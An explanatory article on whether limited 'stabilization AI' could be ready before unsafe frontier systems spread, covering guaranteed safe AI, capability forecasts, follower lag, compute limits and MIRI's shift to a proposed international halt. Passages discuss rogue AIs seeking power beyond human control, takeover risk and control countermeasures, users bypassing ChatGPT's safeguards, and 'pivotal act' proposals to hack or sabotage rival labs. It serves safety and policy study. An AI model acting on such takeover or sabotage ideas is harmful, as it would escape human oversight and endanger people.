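# Whether safe stabilization AI could be ready before unsafe frontier systems spread

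## What stabilization AI is and what being ready in time means

Stabilization AI is an AI system designed to end or contain the danger from unsafe AI, with no more ability than that job needs. So far it exists only as proposals. The danger is that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended, or help someone carry out an attack, with results humanity could not undo. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could cause such a catastrophe by building or releasing unsafe advanced AI. A company that makes its own products safer does not end that period, because another developer can still build something dangerous. A stabilization system is supposed to protect everyone, including people who never use it, and it doesn't have to win the commercial race to do so.

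An early statement of the reasoning came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In a year-end fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity will need a long stable period to work out what future it wants, and that anyone who makes irreversible choices about that future under time pressure will probably make catastrophic ones. So the emergency has to end first, and the system that ends it doesn't need to know what a good future looks like. (MIRI itself has moved on: as MIRI (2024) explained, it turned in 2023 to seeking an international halt.)

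A "limited" stabilization AI has only the capabilities it needs. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains this in response to readers who thought MIRI was recommending a bare minimum of safety work. Each extra capability is one more thing developers have to get right and one more place where the system can fail, so even a team that has over-engineered its system for safety benefits from limiting its capabilities. Those limits can't replace safety work, though. When a reader of the post asked about running an imperfect design at a scale where it should behave well, the reply was that a developer who has to rely heavily on this is probably in a really bad state. The system should fail safely even if it turns out much smarter than anyone planned.

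Most of the jobs proposed for stabilization AI are defensive. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe an AI software engineer that rewrites old code into versions with a mathematical proof that they contain no bugs. This would remove many of the openings that human or AI hackers could use, which they think matters most for water supply, power grids and nuclear plants. They also suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds systems that watch for rogue AIs, meaning AIs that seek power outside human control, and systems that speed up vaccines and disease surveillance in case a rogue AI tries a biological attack.

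Some AI safety writers imagine a single decisive action, called a "pivotal act". Carlsmith thinks this is misleading, because the needed improvements could come from many separate, undramatic actions by different people and systems. If he is right, there may be no single day on which the world becomes safe, so any deadline is somewhat approximate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Before anyone hands a system control of something important, they need a reason to trust it, and good test results are a weak one. Testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point to ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. What they propose instead, guaranteed safe AI, rests the case for safety on three components:

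- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and how the AI's actions affect it, including whatever the modellers are unsure about.
- A **safety specification** is a formal statement of what must not happen, written in terms of the world model.
- A **verifier** checks the AI system against the specification, given the world model. Its output may be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or (weaker) an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time grows.

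A controller for a power grid makes a convenient small example, and Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, uses one. The world model is a set of equations for the grid's physical constraints. The specification might require that voltage never drops below a set level and that so many minutes of backup power are always available. Suppose the operator will tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of a blackout per year, the figure Dalrymple gives for dangerous failures in nuclear safety standards. The guarantee then reads:

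P(blackout within a year, given the world model) ≤ 1/10,000

The AI has to produce a proof of this, and a separate program checks the proof before the operator switches the controller on. Afterwards the operator keeps checking that the model still matches the real grid.

A proof that holds "given the world model" depends on that model being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the grid model had a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong each day, an invented figure, the formula would give about 0.9964 over 365 days. That leaves a 0.36% chance that the model fails at some point in the year, in which case the proof gives no guarantee. This is 36 times the risk the proof allowed for.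 A sceptic could also argue that the world is too complicated to model well enough at all. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down. This seems right, but written assumptions can still be false, and the guarantee depends on them.

Specifications are harder to write for broader jobs. Engineers routinely write them for automated controllers, but nobody has a good formal definition of "harmful advice" for a chatbot, partly because whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the person who takes it. The method therefore suits narrow jobs better, which is one reason it turns up so often in proposals for stabilization AI. But stabilization AI doesn't require proofs of this kind. Carlsmith's version relies instead on AI systems that are useful but still unable to take over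 when countermeasures are in place.

### The dates that matter

Proposals rarely state their deadlines in a form that allows comparison. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, hoped to show that AI with quantitative guarantees could bring the risk from rogue AIs down to an acceptable level in under 15 years, a single figure that covers both building the thing and waiting for it to work. It helps to pull these apart. The following letters are this reference's own bookkeeping and come from none of the proposals:

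- R is the date on which the safe system works.
- D is the time it then needs to take effect, for instance to get verified software into power stations.
- F is the date on which someone can first build a dangerous system.
- S is the lag between F and the point where that capability is widespread.
- H is any delay that people manage to buy, by agreement, regulation or voluntary restraint.

Suppose first that nobody can restrain the first builder. Then the danger begins as soon as the dangerous system can exist, and the protection must already be in place:

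R + D < F + H

Now suppose the first builder is cautious, or a government can make it behave. The danger then waits until the capability reaches people whom nobody can restrain, and the deadline moves back by S:

R + D < F + H + S

The window is the time between a stabilization system taking effect and unsafe systems becoming too strong or too widespread to contain. If unsafe systems reach that point first, there is no window.

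The numbers in this example are invented and are not forecasts. The safe system works in January 2030 (R) and needs 24 months to take effect (D), so protection arrives in January 2032. Someone could build a dangerous system in January 2031 (F), but a general agreement holds everyone back for 6 months (H), and the capability then takes another 18 months to spread (S). Under the first test the deadline is July 2031, and protection arrives six months too late. Under the second it is January 2033, which leaves a year to spare. The technology is the same in both cases, so whether it is ready in time depends entirely on whether anyone can restrain the first builder.

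The second test adds H to S, which is valid only if the delay binds every developer. If the leading developer pauses alone for six months, its rivals carry on and the capability still becomes widespread in July 2032, which is F plus S. The window is then six months instead of twelve. A leader who slows down alone uses up its lead, which is why MIRI wrote that a responsible project would need a lead large enough to allow substantial time for safety work.

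The test also treats R and D as single values, but each protective job has its own. A kill switch on AI chips or a few pieces of verified software could come early, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that partial successes like these would be worth having even if the ambitious versions never arrive. Defending a whole society against a hostile system smarter than any human could take much longer, so a plan might be in time for one threat and years late for another.

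### Why R and F move together

Safety researchers mostly can't work towards R without F moving too, because most of the proposals build the safe system out of frontier models, which are the most capable AI systems in existence, released or not.

The dependence shows at several points. Dalrymple planned a safeguard in which every AI component starts from a pre-trained frontier model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find. Their sketch of how to train an expert-level proving system begins by having an "ASL-3" model index the whole literature of mathematics and computer science. The label comes from a scale by the AI company Anthropic, and it covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. So by their own classification, the first tool on the path to the verifier is already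 a somewhat dangerous model. (The prover itself could be much safer. They would confine it to mathematics and code and let it act only on a theorem-checking program.)

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds Dalrymple's programme, encountered the same dependence in practice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities his programme needed would now probably arrive soon "by default", which moves R earlier. He also said that shorter timelines meant the programme had to make an impact sooner, which moves the deadline earlier too.

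Whether this is good or bad news depends on the gap. Subtract R from both sides and the first test becomes:

D < (F − R) + H

The second is the same with S added. The calendar years no longer matter, only whether the time between useful models and dangerous ones, plus any delay people can add, is longer than the time the safe system needs to take effect. If useful and dangerous models sit at fixed levels of capability, doubling the speed of progress halves the time between them. In the invented example, F − R falls from twelve months to six. Protection then misses the first deadline by a year instead of six months, and the window under the second test shrinks from twelve months to six. This assumes that S stays at 18 months, which is optimistic if imitators speed up too.

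D might shrink too, since AI labour can rewrite and verify software much faster than people do. But parts of it are hard to speed up. In *Safeguarded AI*, the same programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann notes that as machines take over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Regulators and grid operators also have to decide to adopt the result. Auditing and adoption won't obviously become twice as fast when the models do. Ammann also leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, R could slip even while the models get stronger.

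One response is to push R forward without moving F. According to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post critical of the idea, the researchers Greenblatt and Stastny have suggested speeding up the particular skills that safety research needs while holding back general capability as far as possible. But their list of those skills includes AI research and development, and an AI that is good at that can also build the next frontier model. They acknowledge this tradeoff, and the approach may push F forward too.

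The other response is to choose carefully when to slow down. If everyone stops frontier development before the useful models exist, R and F are both delayed and the gap between them hardly changes, apart from what human researchers achieve in the meantime. A pause that starts after the useful models arrive but before the dangerous ones do lengthens the gap directly. Carlsmith calls this zone the "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. If people can only manage a limited amount of restraint, he would rather they used it there. He isn't confident that the zone will exist, or that it would last long if it did. He also understands why others distrust a plan to develop AI quickly until it is almost dangerous and stop at the last moment, and he acknowledges that earlier pauses might make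 later ones easier because governments and companies would have had some practice.

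## How fast the frontier moves and how soon others catch up

Nobody has a test that would identify F, the date on which someone can first build a dangerous system. Forecasters mostly use a stand-in, the point where AI can do the work of AI researchers. A developer with such an AI could run thousands of copies to work on the next model, and superintelligence (AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every task) might follow quickly. F could still come before or after this milestone. A model might help with a devastating cyberattack long before it can run a research programme, and automated research might take a while to produce anything uncontrollable. But people have collected more evidence about this milestone than about any other.

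### Time horizons

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their difficulty by how long they take skilled professionals who are paid to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

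In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. (The two endpoints alone would give 4.2 months, which is fairly close given that the tasks changed in between.)

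METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. The set METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, and only 31 took people eight hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the resulting time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

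An error in the level of the time horizon has a limited effect on forecasts as long as the doubling time is right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, but the data needed to check this were not available.

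Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't always equally hard, though. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability. Today's best models have horizons well past 30 minutes. Nobody can tell from the old tasks whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply beyond 27 hours.

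A bigger problem, which METR acknowledges, is that the tasks are much tidier than real work. The people who set the times had no background on the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead, the models did substantially worse.

Progress may also be faster on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design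 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness could help stabilization AI. Machine-checked proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, while choosing a research direction depends on judgment. If the pattern lasts, models that are good at verification could arrive well before models that can run AI research alone, which would make F − R larger. But writing a correct specification also takes judgment, so this would help with only part of what the safe system needs.

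### What agents do inside the labs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the everyday research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

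A success rate of 46% on these tasks suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. At METR's doubling time, a ninefold gap equals a little under a year of progress. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep back those they expect it to fail.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is much larger than this and growing. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons and compared these with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on September 1, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

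That last ratio looks inflated. METR's measurements for public models only reached 27 hours in November, even at the easier 50% level, so the conversion probably overstates what METR would have found. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the gap between tests and real work stays fixed at 9 or even 41 times, F arrives a year or so later than the tests suggest. If real work improves at a slower rate, the delay could be several years. Four months of data from one company can't settle which is happening, and Naam responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead or that some of the tasks were impossible.

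In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top the Epoch index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, which adds some support for the sceptical side.

But an agent that often fails when working alone can still make its user much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task, with an easily measured result, so the 1.8-times speed-up probably doesn't carry over to research in general.

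METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers research in general at one company. METR estimated that capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, a finding the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

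### Forecasts

METR's assessment strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

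They tried several methods, and most of them gave dates in 2027:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff report about how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Running their existing model and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

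The February date deserves the least weight. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November 2026. When something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and then we can't learn much from the few runs that match. The forecasters looked for what went wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. The methods also aren't independent, since several rely on data about Anthropic. If Anthropic's true acceleration is closer to 1.3 times than to 2, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

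Sentinel, another forecasting group, expects somewhat slower progress. It moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

Estimates based on time horizons can give even later dates, depending on which data one trusts. Suppose AI can replace a company's software engineers once its horizon reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one in April, though at 80% success. The calculations below use the easier 50% level and are not the forecasters' own.

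| Starting point, autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, on METR's tasks | 3.6 months | autumn 2028 |
| 3 hours, roughly, on OpenAI's internal tasks | 3.6 months | summer 2029 |
| 3 hours, as above | 7 months | spring 2032 |

A doubling time of seven months is about the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025. Changing the starting point moves the date by less than a year, while changing the doubling time moves it by almost three years. None of the rows accounts for AI speeding up its own development, which would bring the dates forward, or for its weakness at judgment, which would push them back. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised a more basic doubt about such calculations in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saying it was unclear what horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

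In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on past questions) and the public were the furthest off, and both expected too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expects faster progress than most people do, yet he predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

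This is a reason to distrust forecasts of late dates. But mathematical work is among the easiest to check, and a forecaster who was too cautious about FrontierMath could still be right about messy research. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

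2027 to 2029 seems the most sensible range for the arrival of AI that automates research, with a real chance of a date in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, so a plan that depends on knowing F to within a few months is not safe.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its capabilities become widespread on the day it is released. The time these models take to catch up with the leading ones is therefore a reasonable first estimate of S, the time a dangerous capability takes to spread.

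Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by around three months on average in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). It found that Chinese models, open or closed, trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14, in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026). Epoch combines many benchmark scores into one index, finds the first follower that matches each leading model, and counts the months between the two releases. Both figures date from around the start of 2026, so they don't show whether followers have kept up with the acceleration since. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are still some months behind.

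Estimates of the lag differ partly because they compare different groups of models. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese models are closed. The choice of measure can matter even more. Cottier, You and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, found lags from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark, and about 15 months when they compared the computing power used in training. A combined index hides this spread. Followers can also tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

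Measuring from public release dates also probably underestimates S. S starts when the developer has the model, which may be months before the public can use it, as happened when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A follower that matches a public model three months after release could be six or nine months behind the unreleased one.

A model a few months behind the leader is now much less capable. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind a leader with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 7 hours, and one three months behind would have about 15 hours. The gap could widen further if leaders use their best models internally to speed up research while followers have only weaker ones.

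The invented example in the previous section set S at 18 months, which now looks too high. In that example, protection arrived a year before the second deadline. If S is seven months and everything else stays the same, protection arrives one month before the deadline, and if S is three months, it arrives three months after. Restraining the first builder still helps, but it gains much less time than the example suggested.

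Two shortcuts could reduce S further. One is distillation, in which the follower pays for access to the leader's model, collects its answers to many questions, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. A developer that keeps its best model private makes distillation much harder.

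Keeping a model private does not prevent theft. If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method used to train it, and possibly the model's parameters. A government that stole the parameters would catch up as soon as it had enough chips to run them. It would probably keep them to itself, so the capability wouldn't be widespread, but the first developer's government might have no way to restrain the government that stole them. By the tests in the previous section, this would be nearly as bad as open release.

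### Cheaper training and limits on compute

Followers can reach a given level of ability without copying anyone if they can wait, because cheaper chips and more efficient training methods lower the cost each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of this. The "access effect" is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability. The "performance effect" is that each actor, including the leaders, can train a better model with the resources it already has.

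A small calculation shows both effects. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Take a leader who can spend 10^26 operations on a training run and a follower who can spend 10^24, a hundredth as much. If both budgets stay fixed and both use the latest methods, the follower reaches the leader's present ability after:

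ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

By the time the follower reaches the leader's old capability, the leader can do with 10^26 operations what would take 10^28 with today's methods. The leader is still a hundredfold ahead in effective compute.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the actors with the most compute will tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare defences. Stabilization AI would have to be used in that same period. Whether a continued lead helps after that depends on the threat. A better model can find and fix software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but it may not help much against a pathogen that a weaker model can already design.

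The measured lag of three to seven months is far shorter than 2.6 years, so the closest followers are not just waiting for training to get cheaper. They have large budgets, and they learn from published methods and from the leaders' models. Waiting for costs to fall matters more for small companies, criminal groups and others who could never afford a frontier training run.

For them the fall in cost is dramatic. At sixfold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls a thousandfold in:

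ln(1,000) / ln(6) ≈ 3.9 years

A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^23. Assume a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, which are round figures for an Nvidia H100. The final training run would cost about $140 million today and about $140,000 after 3.9 years, even if chips got no cheaper. A cluster of 1,000 such chips could finish the later run in about three days. These estimates leave out the cost of data, staff and failed experiments.

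The sixfold rate is uncertain. At threefold a year, the thousandfold fall would take 6.3 years. Small actors may also gain less than the headline rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help more in larger training runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed. But if AI is already speeding up research, the rate could rise. Doubling the pace would turn sixfold a year into 36-fold, and the thousandfold fall would take less than two years.

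All this is a problem for laws and agreements that define dangerous AI by training compute. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an outside inspector would have trouble telling whether a model exceeds the threshold.

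A regulator could keep lowering the compute limit. To keep a fixed capability out of reach while the compute it requires falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10^26 would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After 3.9 years it would be 10^23, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and many companies and universities would need permission for ordinary work.

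Limiting a developer's total compute might work better for a while than limiting single training runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A cap on total compute would also slow those experiments, and therefore the fall in cost. It would do less about published algorithms, which anyone with a modest number of chips can use.

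## MIRI's move from a minimal aligned system to an international halt

In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI worked backwards from a good long-term future, asking at each step what would most likely have to come first. The chain soon reaches the end of the acute risk period, which MIRI thought would require some new technology. It expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs at human level across all kinds of thinking) to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. So people would have to use an AGI to make the world safe from AGI, and the rest of the chain is about how a developer could get one it could trust:

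- The system should be a "minimal aligned AGI". It reliably does what its developers intend, and it has only the abilities needed to end the acute risk period. It would automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
- Its developers need a large technological lead, tight security and trustworthy leadership. MIRI believed that no existing project met all of its conditions.
- They also need to understand the system from the inside, well enough to explain which problem each part is working on and why the parts are safe together.
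- Leading researchers therefore have to choose designs that allow this understanding from the start. MIRI expected that most other designs would take years of extra work to align afterwards.

MIRI aimed its own research at the last item. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not planning to build an AGI itself. The post gives no date for any of the steps.

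In this plan, the safe system is itself an AGI, so a developer who can build it could already have built a dangerous one. R (the date the safe system works) therefore can't come before F (the date someone can first build a dangerous system). The plan works only if the developer's lead is longer than the extra time spent on safety plus the time the system then takes to protect the world. Developers went on to build large language models, which nobody understands in the way MIRI wanted. If aligning the wrong kind of design takes years, nobody has a long enough lead, because the closest followers are now three to seven months behind the frontier.

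### A narrow task instead of good behaviour in general

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the kind of system MIRI had in mind. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, written largely by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.) A task-directed AGI carries out orders from people, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own, so its makers would have to give it a nearly complete account of what is good.

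It's hard to specify "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients, but probably easier than specifying everything people value. A task-directed system can also ask its users what they meant, if it notices that an order is ambiguous, and it needs only enough ability for the task. But the goal has to limit effort by counting as fully met at some point, because an AI told to paint one car pink could otherwise keep using more resources to become slightly more certain that the car is pink. Arbital suggests that this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also creates a new problem, because a powerful system that obeys orders will tempt its users to misuse it.

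In the comments, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubted that the restriction adds much safety. He argued that consulting people on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. He thought an AI that predicts what its users would say could skip most of these consultations, and that its errors would mostly be harmless, because predicting that people don't want to die takes no subtle grasp of human values. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for plans people would approve might find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. Whoever is right about safety, Christiano's point about speed matters for the deadline, because a system that waits for people at every step takes longer to protect anyone.

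The task also has to be big enough to matter. Researchers now use "pivotal act" to mean an event that decisively wins or drastically improves humanity's chances. Arbital's *Pivotal act* keeps the definition strict so that researchers can't justify easy projects with vague claims of relevance. Curing cancer wouldn't count, nor would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Making people much smarter than anyone alive today would count. So would an AGI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, since each could then do more than 800 years of alignment work in a month.

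It is hard to find a task that is both narrow and big enough. Arbital describes an AI that can only prove theorems chosen in advance, with a program that checks each proof and then discards the proof. This would be extremely safe, but nobody has found an obvious way to save the world with it. Most tasks that are big enough seem to need general intelligence, which brings back much of the danger.

### Who should do the shutting down

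Preventing hostile superintelligences could mean stopping other people's projects by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first lab with a safe AGI should do this. The methods he listed included hacking into competitors' systems and sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware.

Critch, an AI researcher, objects mainly to the effects of planning a pivotal act, before anyone carries it out. Staff change jobs, so competitors would find out that the lab was willing to attack them. Fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, they would race harder and take more risks. Inside the lab, staff would start to distrust one another, and whoever had the technology would feel pressure to use it before competitors could respond. If he is right, the planning brings F forward and leaves everyone less time for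 safety.

Critch also thinks the argument for the plan has a gap. Even if AGI is dangerous and unsafe projects will cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops them, it doesn't follow that the first lab has to stop them. A lab will probably build startling systems before it gets to AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. Critch supports humanity having ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

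Several readers agreed with Critch about the harm but thought he was too hopeful about institutions. One pointed out that calling this the UN's job does little good without a way to convince the UN to care. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other, so a group with little political influence needs a more powerful AI. Critch then proposed, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that many people and institutions bring about the change together, which takes more coordination but involves less extreme risks. According to one commenter's paraphrase, Yudkowsky answered that Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", would still need steps outside what is politically acceptable.

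### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI used to share these doubts about governments. In its January 2024 strategy update, it explained that an international halt had seemed so obviously difficult that, until recently, it had put much more hope in a technical solution. But in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2024 MIRI thought the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

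GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, arriving in about 2032. MIRI considered its policy work very unlikely to save the world, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments weren't ready to halt AI development, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop it later. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier research.

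One reader of the strategy update thought MIRI was giving up too early. The reader argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure says little about how hard the problem is. Scientific breakthroughs can also come suddenly, as special relativity did, and the reader thought someone might solve alignment within ten years. The reader is right that MIRI's own failure proves little. But ten years from 2024 is 2034, and the forecasts in the previous section mostly put AI that automates research between 2027 and 2029, so even on this reader's view, alignment could easily come too late without a delay.

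### The draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence. The treaty limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
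|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only approved techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned |

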